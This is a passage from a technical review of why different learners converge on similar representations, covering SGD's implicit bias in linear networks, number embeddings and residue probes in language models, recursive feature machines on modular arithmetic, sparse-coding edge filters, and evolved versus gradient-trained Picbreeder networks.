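They also found that SGD can produce different representations in two networks that can compute exactly the same functions, if their weights are parameterized differently. Their layers had the form $I+W$, so each layer passed its input along and added a correction. When they replaced each $W$ with a product of two matrices, the corrections shrank to zero and the hidden layer became a copy of the input, even with uneven noise. The gradient with respect to each factor is multiplied by the other factor, so the gradient noise vanishes when both are zero.

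### Data and optimizer together

In this model, the data determine which functions fit, and the optimizer determines which of the equally good ways of computing them a network learns. The resulting alignment therefore depends on both the world and inductive bias. The similarities between inputs depend on $V$, $\Sigma_x$ and $\Sigma_\varepsilon$, which are all properties of the data, but only because both networks learn with SGD. With gradient flow on the same data, each network's representation would depend on its random initialization.

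This result also suggests that SGD might be a source of the preference for robust solutions that Braun and colleagues studied. For a two-layer network with equal label noise in all directions, SGD's extra term is a weighted version of $\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$, the sum that those solutions minimize. This weighting affects only the overall scale of the representation, so ordinary training can select the same similarities without added parameter noise.

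Ziyin and Chuang argue that this mechanism is none of the three causes proposed by Huh and colleagues, because it involves a single task and all the competing solutions compute the same function. They are right about multitasking, but capacity and simplicity still play some part. The networks need enough capacity to represent $V$. In the worked example, a network with only one hidden unit would have a CKA of 0.71 with a wider one. SGD's extra term also favours small weights and small hidden activity, which makes the network simpler in one sense but doesn't simplify the function it computes.

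### How far the proof extends

The theorem identifies the minima of the entropic loss but does not prove that SGD reaches them, which Ziyin and Chuang leave to future work. The drift towards these minima can also be slow. In simulations by Arditi and colleagues, it was clearest after the network had reached the lowest average error. The drift is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the early alignment that Kapoor and colleagues found in image classifiers.

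The proof also requires the remaining error to be independent of the input, which is unrealistic for language. Some contexts leave only one plausible next word and others leave hundreds, so the size of the error depends heavily on the preceding text. Ziyin and Chuang acknowledge that perfect alignment fails in such cases.

The evidence from nonlinear networks is limited. Ziyin and colleagues trained pairs of six-layer networks on handwritten digits, scrambling one network's inputs with a random matrix. Every layer of one network became closely aligned with every layer of the other, whether the networks were linear or used the nonlinear function tanh. However, they trained these networks with Adam, while the theorem concerns plain SGD. They also report positive CKA between large vision transformers, but used only 300 images. With so few images and layers at least 768 units wide, even unrelated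 random features would score about 0.7, so this comparison adds little evidence.

Real vision and language models are far from perfectly aligned. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (October 2026), Balestriero and LeCun reported a best mKNN score of 0.184 on the pictures and captions from the original experiment. The highest score among the ordinary language models they tested was 0.154, from a model with 72 billion parameters.

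Later proofs show that other parts of training can also align networks. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) analyse a linear autoencoder. They confirm that under gradient flow, different random starts keep CKA below 1 however much data there is. With weight decay, two runs on the same data agree. This is consistent with the first item on Ziyin and Chuang's list, because weight decay removes the influence of the random start but not that of the input's coordinates. If both networks in the worked example received the same input, $Z_Ax$, weight decay would give both of them $(2x_1,x_2)$, and CKA would be 1.

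Small starting weights can have a similar effect even when the labels contain no noise. Without this noise, SGD's extra term is zero at every perfect fit, so it doesn't distinguish between them. In *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026) study this case in two-layer nonlinear networks that learn a linear target. They prove that if the starting weights are small enough, SGD turns every hidden unit towards one of two opposite directions, although infinitely many other arrangements would fit perfectly. The random start determines how much each unit contributes, but it should have little effect on the similarities between inputs, because these depend on the total contribution in each direction, which the target fixes.

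Balestriero and LeCun's proof does not require any particular optimizer. They call the theorem about deep linear networks the closest earlier proof they know of. One part of their objective trains networks to give related inputs similar vectors, and another forces the vectors to vary equally in all directions. Suppose that pictures and texts both identify every state of the world, and that the same pairs of states count as related in both. Training one network on pictures and another on texts is then the same mathematical problem in different coordinates. If its solution is unique up to rotation, the two networks must learn the same representation, up to rotation.

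The objective can do this because it applies directly to the representation, so inserting a matrix $T$ that stretches the space would violate it. In deep linear networks, the objective depends only on the product of the layers, so it cannot rule out such a matrix. Similarly, next-word prediction determines a language model's last layer only up to an invertible linear map. The optimizer, weight decay or starting weights could therefore still influence which representation a language model learns, but none of these proofs covers that case.

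## How data, architecture, optimizer and tokenizer shape number representations

Where proofs are missing, experimenters can train many small language models and change one factor at a time. Fu and colleagues did this to study how models represent whole numbers. Almost all of their models developed one property in their number representations, but only some developed a second property that is more useful for arithmetic.

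### Peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10

Many language models have one token for each number from 0 to 999. Let $e(n)$ be the embedding, or fixed vector, of the token for $n$, and put the $N$ embeddings in numerical order. The Fourier transform

$$F_\nu=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{n}\bigl(\cos 2\pi\nu n-i\sin 2\pi\nu n\bigr)\,e(n)$$

measures how strongly they repeat with frequency $\nu$. A frequency of 1/10, for example, means a repetition every ten numbers, or a period of 10.

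Large language models, GloVe and raw counts of numbers share peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. Fu and colleagues also found these peaks in every other system they examined, including recurrent networks such as Mamba. Since the raw counts involve no model, the peaks must already be present in the frequencies of numbers in text.

Those frequencies reflect how people write numbers. Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, counted the numbers in a collection of about 100 million words. The number 100 occurs 14,819 times, 99 occurs 881 times and 101 occurs 429 times. Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2025), in *The compositional nature of number concepts*, compared the number words from 1 to 99 in books in six languages. After allowing for small numbers being more common than large ones, multiples of 10 had by far the largest advantage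 in frequency, followed by multiples of 5 and then of 3 and 2, while multiples of 7 had no advantage. Rounding partly explains this pattern. Jansen and Pollmann (2001), in *On Round Numbers*, trace it in four languages to a preference for the base of the number system and for doubling and halving.

Rounding to tens could produce all three peaks by itself. If every multiple of 10 occurs ten times and every other number once, the counts have equal power at the frequencies 1/10, 2/10, 3/10, 4/10 and 5/10, which correspond to periods of 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2. A peak at period 2 can therefore appear when even numbers other than multiples of 10 are no more common than odd numbers.

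In earlier work, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families and found that the 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all of them. They chose 63 because it was the largest number that gave perfect agreement. They suggest that close matches between models could result from architecture and optimization, but much of the agreement on frequencies may simply come from the text. The text is harder to credit for their other finding, that a probe built from sine waves could usually recover a number's exact value from a model's internal activity, because this takes more than a few shared frequency peaks.

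OLMo 2 32B is an exception to the pattern. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, found little sign of waves in this model, although it made errors on only 0.05% of additions. Štefánik and colleagues did not include it in their comparison because they left out models with more than 30 billion parameters.

### Separating numbers by their remainders

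The second property concerns residues. The residue of $n$ modulo $T$ is the remainder after dividing $n$ by $T$. Modulo 10 it is the last digit, and modulo 2 it tells odd numbers from even ones. Fu and colleagues trained linear probes to predict a number's residue from its embedding. They scored the probes by Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for guessing:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{accuracy}-1/T}{1-1/T}.$$

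Guessing gives 0 and a perfect probe gives 100%. For the last digit, an accuracy of 86.9% corresponds to a kappa of 85.4%.

Fu and colleagues call agreement on the peaks spectral convergence and the separation of residue classes geometric convergence. Their theorem states that the peaks are necessary for the separation but not sufficient. Let

$$\Phi_T=\sum_{\ell=1}^{T-1}\lVert F_{\ell/T}\rVert^2$$

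be the total power at period $T$ and its harmonics. If $N$ is a multiple of $T$, then $\Phi_T/N$ equals the variance of the class averages around the overall average. When $\Phi_T$ is zero, all classes have the same average and a probe has no difference in averages to use. (Strictly, a hand-picked boundary can still beat chance in this case, for example if three even numbers lie at −1, −1 and 2 and three odd ones all lie at 0. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, would not find it.)

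To prove that the peaks are not sufficient, Fu and colleagues place the numbers on a line. Each number's position is its residue plus $B$ times the number of complete cycles below it. For the numbers 0 to 7 and $T=2$, this gives:

| $B$ | Even numbers | Odd numbers | $\Phi_2$ | Best accuracy |
|---:|---|---|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 | 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 0, 3, 6, 9 | 1, 4, 7, 10 | 2 | 62.5% |

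The power at period 2 is the same in both rows, because $B$ moves both classes by the same amount. But in the second row, odd and even numbers alternate along the line, so no single boundary separates them. With 1,000 numbers, the best accuracy would be 50.1%.

Real embeddings have many dimensions, and a probe can ignore variation in directions it doesn't need. The probe fails when numbers within a class vary strongly along the directions that carry the periodic signal. Word frequency can help distinguish 40 from 43, but 43 and 47 are about equally common, so it is little help in distinguishing a last digit of 3 from a last digit of 7.

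### Changing the training text

Fu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million parameters from scratch on roughly 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. In their first experiments, they used a transformer trained with Muon and varied only the text or how much of it the model could use at once.

| Condition | Kappa for the last digit |
|---|---:|
| Original text | 85.4% |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | 77.2% |
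| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| At most 2 numbers visible together | 53.0% |
| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7% |
| Only 1 number visible at a time | 45.0% |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers swapped between documents | 28.8% |
| Each number redrawn at random | chance |

The Fourier peaks stayed nearly the same in every row. In the last condition, the researchers replaced each number with one drawn at random according to the overall frequencies, so the text kept no other information about numbers. Frequencies alone were enough for the peaks but not for the residue classes.

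The swapped text kept natural sequences of numbers but moved them into unrelated documents. This removed the link between a number and the words around it, and kappa fell by two-thirds. Hiding the numbers from one another kept the surrounding words but removed the sequences. The sequences and the surrounding words each support some separation on their own. The surrounding words can help even when numbers never appear together, much as seasonal words were enough to order the months in Karkada and colleagues' experiment.

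The separation seems to matter for arithmetic. When Fu and colleagues trained two of these models further on addition, the one that had seen the original text learned much faster than the one that had seen random numbers. However, the second model had never seen numbers used meaningfully, so it may have lacked more than residue classes.

### Changing the architecture and the optimizer

Next, the researchers trained other kinds of model on the same text. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are recent recurrent networks with a linear running summary, while the LSTM is a recurrent network from the 1990s with a nonlinear one.

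| Model | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---:|---:|
| Transformer | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8% | 69.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| LSTM | not tested | near chance |

Word2vec reached a kappa of 29.3% for the last digit on the same text, and positive PMI reached 27.1%. A lack of context does not explain these low scores, because the transformer with a context of only two tokens scored 40.6%.

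The LSTM had more Fourier power at period 10 than the transformer, but its classes were about a hundred times less separated along the best direction, relative to the variation within classes. Its spectrum closely resembled the spectrum of the raw frequencies, so its embeddings may have captured little else about numbers. Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference.

Adding residual connections raised the LSTM's kappa to 39% for the last digit and 85% for odd and even. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so information can pass through the layer unchanged. The LSTM also differed from the other networks in other ways, including its smaller size, but residual connections account for much of the gap. The transformer, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 all have them. Because the result seems to depend on this shared component, their agreement looks less like three unrelated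 designs reaching the same result.

Muon helped the transformer and Gated DeltaNet but not Mamba-2. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason for the first two results. In the image classifiers and language models they trained, Muon produced wider margins between classes and spread information more evenly across directions than Adam did. Wider margins should make a probe's task easier. But they tested only transformers and convolutional networks, and the Mamba-2 result suggests the advantage does not hold for every architecture.

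Fu and colleagues used Muon only for the weight matrices inside the network, and trained the embeddings with AdamW in the runs with and without Muon. Any effect of Muon on the number embeddings must therefore also be indirect, through its updates to the inner layers.

### Learning numbers from addition alone

Ordinary text reflects human habits that could favour certain periods in number representations. To remove this influence, Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition problems, using tokens of up to three digits. When the numbers had up to nine digits, models trained with either Muon or AdamW developed sharp spectral peaks, and probes recovered residues modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly.

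The way the tokenizer cuts up numbers explains why. To add 457,812 and 216,305, a model has to produce two tokens, 674 and 117. The last one comes from 812 + 305 = 1,117, but the model must output only the remainder after dividing by 1,000. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are matching tokens of the two numbers and $\gamma_i$ is the carry, 0 or 1, each token of the answer is

$$c_i=(a_i+b_i+\gamma_i)\bmod 1000 .$$

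Predicting each output token therefore requires computing a remainder modulo 1,000. The models use the same vectors to read and to predict tokens, so training on this task directly shapes the embeddings. Since 2, 5 and 10 divide 1,000, remainders modulo these numbers are useful for computing the answer.

When both numbers and their sum have at most three digits, each fits in one token and the sum never wraps around. In this setting, the results depended on the optimizer and the random seed. Muon produced peaks at unrelated frequencies. With AdamW, one run memorized for a long time and then suddenly began to solve new problems, while a run with a different seed never did. Probes for the residues stayed near chance.

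This comparison changes the size of the numbers as well as the tokenizer. In a further test, the researchers used six-digit addition throughout. Three-digit tokens led to the usual peaks and residue classes, but six-digit tokens led to neither. This is better evidence that the tokenizer matters, though six-digit tokens require a vocabulary of up to a million numbers, so the model probably saw each token much less often.

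A tokenizer determines both how a model reads numbers and how it must write them. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, tested these separately in small transformers trained on three-digit addition. Some models read whole numbers as single tokens but wrote their answers digit by digit, others did the reverse, and two more groups used the same format for both. Models that wrote single digits learned reliably across ten seeds, while those that wrote whole numbers often did not. The input format made little difference. The answer format mainly affected reliability, since the best models that read digits and wrote whole numbers still reached 98.9% accuracy.

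Tokenization also affected the models' internal activity. Baeumel and colleagues had the models write the last digit first and probed them at the equals sign, just before the answer. In models that wrote single digits, a linear probe could read only the digit due next. In those that wrote whole numbers, it could read all three digits by the last layer. A model with single-token answers can therefore compute the last digit of a sum, which is a residue modulo 10. Fu and colleagues looked for residues in the embeddings and did not find them, but the network may still compute them elsewhere.

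### Periods from notation and from arithmetic

Even addition problems contain one human convention, base ten. Fu and colleagues also trained models on six-digit addition in bases 15 and 16. In base 15, residues modulo 3, 5 and 15 became separable instead of those modulo 2, 5 and 10. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes did no better than chance.

Their explanation is that ten is the product of 2 and 5, which have no common factor. A number's remainders modulo 2 and modulo 5 together determine its last digit, so a network can split the problem into two smaller, independent ones. Fifteen splits into 3 and 5 in the same way, but 16 can't be split into smaller factors that have no common factor. This fits the results but leaves a puzzle, because each token of the answer in base 16 is still a remainder after division by a power of 16, and by the same argument odd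 and even numbers should separate there too.

The periods that all these systems share are thus weak evidence of a common discovery about numbers. In text, they follow from people's fondness for round numbers, and in addition problems, they change with the base. The separable classes require more from the learner, but most of them also follow the notation. In the transformer trained on the original text, kappa was 96.1% modulo 2 and 63.5% modulo 5, but near chance modulo 3, 7 and 9, which one cannot read from the last digit. (The result for 5 also illustrates a limit of linear probes. The last digit determines the residue modulo 5, yet the probe for the last digit did better.)

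Some larger models also separate residue classes that decimal notation does not directly show. Kappa modulo 3 was 34% for Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, 74% for Llama 3.2 with three billion and nearly 100% for Llama 3 with eight billion, although all three were at chance modulo 7. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, reached 84% modulo 7 and 92% modulo 9. Multiples of 7 have no special frequency in the books that Pajot and colleagues examined, and divisibility by 7 does not depend on the base. If other large models trained on different text also separate these classes, their agreement would be better evidence of shared arithmetic structure than the peaks at 2, 5 and 10.

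## Learners other than gradient-trained neural networks

Nearly all the models that separate numbers by their remainders are neural networks trained by gradient descent, so their similar features may come from that shared method. A stricter test is to give the same problem to another kind of learner. If that learner develops the same features, they don't require neural networks or gradient descent, although the learners may still share other biases.

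### A kernel machine that learns features

In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) ran such a test with arithmetic modulo 61, in which 40 + 30 is 9. The learner sees the answers to some of the 3,721 possible sums and has to work out the rest. Neural networks often memorize the training examples first and solve new ones only much later, a delay called grokking.

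The alternative learner was a Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), which adds a feature-learning step to a kernel machine. A kernel machine makes predictions by comparing a new input with every training example:

$$f(x)=\sum_j\alpha_j\,k(x,x_j).$$

The kernel $k$ is a formula for similarity, and the weights $\alpha_j$ come from solving a system of linear equations. An ordinary kernel machine cannot learn which parts of the input matter. An RFM can, because its kernel contains an adjustable matrix $M$, as in $k(x,x')=(x^\top Mx')^2$. At first $M$ is the identity matrix, which treats all inputs alike. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

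1. Fit the kernel machine exactly to the training data.
2. At each training example, calculate how much the prediction would change if each input changed slightly. This gives a gradient $\nabla f(x_j)$. Average the products of these gradients with themselves, $G=\frac1n\sum_j\nabla f(x_j)\,\nabla f(x_j)^\top$, which is called the average gradient outer product (AGOP).
3. Replace $M$ with the square root of $G$ and return to step 1.

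Suppose the prediction rises by 3 for every unit of the first input and does not depend on the second. The gradient is then $(3,0)$ everywhere, so

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}9&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad M=\sqrt G=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

and in the next round the kernel ignores the second input. *xRFM* (2025) describes this as a kind of "supervised" principal component analysis. It picks out the directions that matter most for the answer, whereas the ordinary kind picks out those in which the data vary most.

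Mallinar and colleagues encoded each number as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in that number's position and zeros in the other 60. The RFM fitted its training data perfectly in every round. For the first eight rounds its accuracy on new sums stayed near zero, and then it rose sharply to 100%. The matrix $M$ had been changing steadily all along. For addition and subtraction, it ended up with the form

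$$M=\begin{pmatrix}A&C^\top\\C&A\end{pmatrix}.$$

Block $A$ has one value on its diagonal and another everywhere else. Block $C$, which links the first number to the second, is either circulant, like the table of the seasons, or the mirror image of a circulant matrix.

For multiplication and division, the pattern appears only after the numbers are arranged as successive powers of 2. Modulo 5, for example, these powers are 2, 4, 3 and 1. Multiplying two numbers then amounts to adding their exponents, so 2 × 4 = 3 corresponds to 1 + 2 = 3.

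Neural networks with one hidden layer developed the same block pattern in $W_1^\top W_1$, a matrix that summarizes their first-layer weights. As with the months, the circulant pattern leads to Fourier waves, which turn addition into multiplication:

$$e^{2\pi i ka/61}\cdot e^{2\pi i kb/61}=e^{2\pi i k(a+b)/61}.$$

Earlier researchers had found neural networks that add in this way. Mallinar and colleagues prove that a kernel machine with suitable circulant features performs the same computation. Their proof uses a separate feature matrix for each possible answer and assumes that the training data contain every pair, so it doesn't quite cover the RFM in the experiment.

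### Biases that the RFM shares with networks

A recursive feature machine (RFM) has no layers or random starting weights, and it does not use gradient descent to fit its parameters. Explanations of grokking that depend on any of these, or on the size of a network's weights, therefore cannot be general. But the RFM and the neural network still had a lot in common.

Both received the same one-hot vectors. These put all numbers at equal distances, so they give no hint of the order of the numbers, but they do give each number a coordinate of its own. Both learners also minimized squared error. In the main comparison, the network squared the activity of each hidden unit, so like the quadratic kernel it could compute only weighted sums of products of two inputs. The two learners were therefore choosing from the same family of functions. (RFMs with a different kernel also learned the task, so this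 family isn't essential.)

The feature update comes from research on neural networks. Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues observed that a trained network's AGOP closely matches its weights, a regularity they call the neural feature ansatz. This observation led them to propose the RFM, according to *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026). Simon and colleagues list the ansatz among the simple empirical laws of deep learning. An RFM is thus closer to a simplified model of a neural network than to an unrelated learner. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) runs the same loop with a rival update, including on modular arithmetic, but that update also comes from a theory of how networks learn.

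The task may also favour circulant features. Adding 1 to the first number and subtracting 1 from the second leaves the sum unchanged, so it would be natural for a learner to treat both pairs alike. But symmetry is only part of the explanation. Adding 1 to the first number alone relabels all the answers, which doesn't change the AGOP. If the training data contained every pair, this second symmetry would force all entries of $C$ to be equal, and $C$ would be useless. The useful pattern can arise only because a random training set breaks the symmetry, which fits the title of *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*.

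Mallinar and colleagues point out that infinitely many functions give the right answers, and that a much more compact solution than the learners' exists. It places each number on a circle by its sine and cosine, so that four values describe a pair. Neither learner used this solution, and the features of both had high rank. Their similarity therefore points to a shared bias rather than to the task having only one efficient solution. Mallinar and colleagues leave open what general principle lies behind it.

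It is less clear how closely the features learned by recursive feature machines (RFMs) and neural networks agree. Kernel machines with randomly generated circulant features did even better than RFMs that had to learn theirs, so an RFM and a network could both succeed with quite different circulant matrices. Mallinar and colleagues report correlations above 0.92, but these are between each network's weights and its own average gradient outer product (AGOP), not between networks and RFMs.

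Later work helps explain why RFMs learn useful features. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) shows that the first fit can reveal which input directions matter even when it captures only the simplest part of the target, and the next round then amplifies those directions. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (Cheng, Kiani and colleagues, 2026) proves for a linear version that the feature matrix stays close to the one that unlimited data would produce, with an error that shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$ for $n$ examples and a target of dimension $d$. Two such machines trained on separate large samples from the same source therefore learn nearly the same features. Both results concern targets that depend on only a few directions, whereas modular arithmetic involves high-rank features.

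RFMs and neural networks are not interchangeable, though. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) proposes a modified RFM to close a gap between the two on mathematical tasks with corrupted data.

### Edge filters from three simpler algorithms

The Gabor-like filters in the first layers of image networks resemble many cells in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Each of these cells responds to edges of a particular orientation in a small part of the visual field. In an older comparison, three much simpler algorithms, none derived from deep networks, develop similar filters when applied to small patches of natural images.

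Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced one of them, sparse coding, in 1996. It describes each patch $x$ as a weighted sum of features $\phi_i$ and tries to use only a few of them at a time. A common form of the objective is

$$\Bigl\lVert x-\sum_i a_i\phi_i\Bigr\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i\lvert a_i\rvert .$$

The first term is the error in reconstructing the patch. The second is a penalty with strength $\lambda$ on the coefficients $a_i$, which pushes most of them to zero. The algorithm alternates between finding the best coefficients for each patch and adjusting the features slightly to reduce the error. It also limits the length of the features, because otherwise the coefficients could shrink while the features grew.

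A two-pixel example shows how the penalty selects features. The features could be the single pixels, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, or their sum and difference, $(0.71,0.71)$ and $(0.71,-0.71)$. Both sets can reconstruct any patch perfectly, so only the penalty $\sum\lvert a_i\rvert$ distinguishes them.

| Patch | Penalty with single pixels | Penalty with sum and difference |
|---|---:|---:|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1.41 |
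| (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 1 |

If two pixels light up one at a time, representing them takes fewer active features when each pixel has its own feature. If they usually light up together, with the same or opposite signs, it takes fewer when the features are their sum and difference. In natural images, neighbouring pixels along an edge tend to change together, so an edge-shaped feature can replace many smaller ones.

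Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski obtained similar filters in 1997 with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for filters whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible. Adam Coates, Andrew Ng and colleagues later obtained them with k-means, which sorts patches into groups and represents each group by a typical member. Their version represents each patch as a multiple of a single feature, so it is the most extreme form of sparse coding. ICA is also closely related to sparse coding, because the most independent outputs for natural images are usually near zero and only occasionally large.

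Sparse coding, ICA and k-means are all biased toward sparse descriptions. Sparse coding and ICA adjusted their features by gradient steps, but k-means only sorts inputs into clusters and averages each cluster. None used labels or more than one layer of features, so a system can learn edge filters without being a deep network or being trained to classify.

### Images, sparsity and preprocessing

Natural images alone are not enough to produce edge filters. Principal component analysis, which uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels, finds waves that extend across the whole patch. It cannot find edges, because very different images can have the same correlations. In the two-pixel example, suppose one dataset contains only the patches $(\pm1,0)$ and $(0,\pm1)$, and another only $(\pm0.71,\pm0.71)$, all equally often. In both datasets the pixels are uncorrelated and have a variance of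 ½, but sparse coding learns different features from each.

A sparsity penalty alone does not make the algorithm learn edges, because the features it learns also depend on the images. If the patches are Gaussian noise with equal variance in all directions, every rotation of the features has the same average penalty, so the penalty does not favor edges. Olshausen and Field also tested their algorithm on artificial images. It learned single pixels when the images were composed of independently active pixels, and gratings when they were composed of striped gratings.

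But the images do not have to be natural. In 2008, Mark Albert and colleagues simulated the spontaneous activity that spreads through the developing visual system before an animal has seen anything. An efficient code for these simple patterns also consisted of local, oriented filters, which may help explain why the visual cortex of many newborn animals already resembles that of adults. Edge filters seem to suit a broad class of images containing extended shapes with boundaries. This fits the experiments of Ingrosso and Goldt, whose networks learned local filters only when the synthetic images had sharp edges.

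Preprocessing also contributes. Cutting images into small patches limits the size of the filters. Researchers usually also whiten the patches, which removes the correlations between pixels and gives all directions equal variance. Natural images vary much more in broad areas of light and dark than in fine detail, so whitening makes edges count for more. Coates and Ng found that k-means learned mostly coarse patterns from raw patches and sharp edges from whitened ones.

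The visual cortex has related constraints. Each cell receives signals from a small region of the visual field, and the retina reduces correlations between signals before sending them on. Convolutional networks also limit each unit's input to a small region, but they usually have no explicit sparsity penalty, so the learners do not all share the same biases.

The filters are also similar in general type but often differ in shape. In 2002, Dario Ringach recorded from macaque monkeys and found that many cells had rounder filters, with fewer stripes, than sparse coding and ICA had predicted.

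### Evolved and trained networks that draw the same picture

Different learners arrived at similar features in these cases, but they arrived at different ones in the case of Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small neural network drew each picture by converting the position of every pixel into a colour. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then combined and randomly altered the networks that had drawn them, sometimes adding units or connections. There was no fixed target, but over many generations some lines of descent led to recognizable pictures, such as a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

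Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, rewrote these three evolved networks as ordinary layered networks that produce exactly the same pictures. They then used gradient descent to train randomly initialized networks with the same layers and units to reproduce each picture. The trained networks' pictures looked almost identical to the originals.

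These networks are unusually easy to inspect because their only inputs are positions in the picture, so one can display the activity of any hidden unit as a picture too. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers. In the trained copy, the 12 layers before the output contain a patchwork of irregular patterns, and the symmetry appears only in the finished picture.

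Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time. In the evolved networks, this could make the skull open its mouth or wink, or swing the apple's stem to one side, while in the trained copies it mostly distorted the picture. The researchers call the evolved networks' organization a unified factored representation and the trained copies' a fractured entangled representation.

Two small networks that compute $\lvert x\rvert$ show what "unified" means:

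$$k\,[\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)]\qquad\text{and}\qquad a\max(0,x)+b\max(0,-x).$$

With $k=a=b=1$, the two networks give the same output for every $x$. Changing $k$ to 0.25 in the first network flattens both sides of the graph, whereas changing $a$ in the second flattens only the right side. The first network encodes the symmetry once, while the second is symmetric only because two separate weights happen to be equal.

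A rotation can scramble a network's units without changing any similarities between inputs, so looking at single units may be misleading. Kumar and colleagues therefore also displayed the principal components of the trained skull network, which looked only slightly more orderly. Changing weights along random directions still distorted the trained skull but produced meaningful changes in the evolved one. Networks with more conventional units were fractured too. However, the evidence is mainly visual and comes from three pictures. A score such as CKA would show whether the evolved and trained networks also differ in how similar they make any two pixels. It would also be useful to know whether two separately evolved networks that draw the same skull are organized alike.

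### Possible causes of the difference

The evolved networks and their trained copies had the same layers, types of unit and final output. The units included sine and bell-shaped functions, which make repetition and symmetry easy to express, but only the evolved networks used them this way. The optimizers differed, but so did the objectives, since Picbreeder had no target picture. People's tastes also influenced how the networks evolved. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between iterations 20 and 36, long before anything looked like a skull, and later generations built on it. The evolved networks' tidy organization may therefore partly reflect a human liking for symmetrical pictures.

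Kumar and colleagues do not blame gradient descent itself, citing a 2011 experiment in which Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley used NEAT to evolve networks towards fixed Picbreeder images without human selection. The resulting networks had more units and connections than the original Picbreeder networks, which suggests that aiming at a fixed target may matter more than the choice of algorithm.

An evolved network also uses only a few of the possible connections between layers, whereas gradient descent could use all of them in the trained copies. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved wiring, randomized the remaining weights and retrained the network with Adam. Many hidden units then became symmetrical, although the network never became as well organized as the original.

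Do and colleagues also started from a fully connected trained network, repeatedly removed units that duplicated others in the same layer, and then retrained it. In one case this reduced 5,477 weights to 343 and made the units' pictures more regular. Standard methods that removed as many weights did not have this effect. The number of layers also mattered, and the best number differed from picture to picture. To score the networks, they changed each weight slightly and asked an AI model whether the picture still showed the same object. This measure is rough, because a weight with almost no effect will also pass.

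Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the objective instead. While the main network learns to draw the butterfly, a second network tries to compress and reconstruct the activity of its hidden units. The main network minimizes

$$\mathcal L_{\text{picture}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{reconstruction}},$$

so it does better if its units compute patterns regular enough to compress. Trained in this way with Adam, it drew nearly the same butterfly with visibly more regular units. Gradient descent can therefore find more orderly representations when the objective rewards them, without a long history of human selection. The method also helped a transformer learn division modulo 97. Combined with weight decay, it cut the number of steps the transformer needed to solve new problems to about a twelfth of what weight decay alone required.

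Internal organization also affects what a network can learn next. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) repeatedly trained networks to change one part of a picture, such as opening and closing the skull's mouth, and measured the damage to the rest. After 30 cycles, the evolved networks had suffered less damage than the trained ones in all four tasks of this kind. The evolved networks lost this advantage when the new target was an arbitrary X painted on one side of the skull.

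These four tasks favoured the evolved networks, because Lehman and Stanley had created the target pictures by varying one of those networks' weights. They therefore made two more sets of targets with an image-editing model. The evolved network again preserved the skull better in the end, but its pixel error was larger at first, and it took between 26 and 67 cycles to overtake the trained networks. In another test, they added spare units to the evolved networks without changing the pictures. The more units they added, the more damage later training did, even though the weight that had generated the targets could still be adjusted.

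## Comparisons between brains and artificial networks

People designed all the learners discussed so far, whereas the brain consists of living cells and its wiring evolved. Neuroscientists know of no mechanism in the brain equivalent to backpropagation, the procedure that calculates from a network's final error how each parameter should change. Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, take similar representations in such different systems as evidence of a constraint that acts on both. They also describe the rival explanation that brains and networks form similar representations because they receive similar images, solve similar tasks and share architectural features such as convolution.

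### How researchers score the match

In a typical experiment, people look at thousands of pictures while a machine records their brain activity. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels. fMRI locates activity well, but its signal lags several seconds behind the activity. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures magnetic fields outside the head, which gives precise timing but only a rough location.

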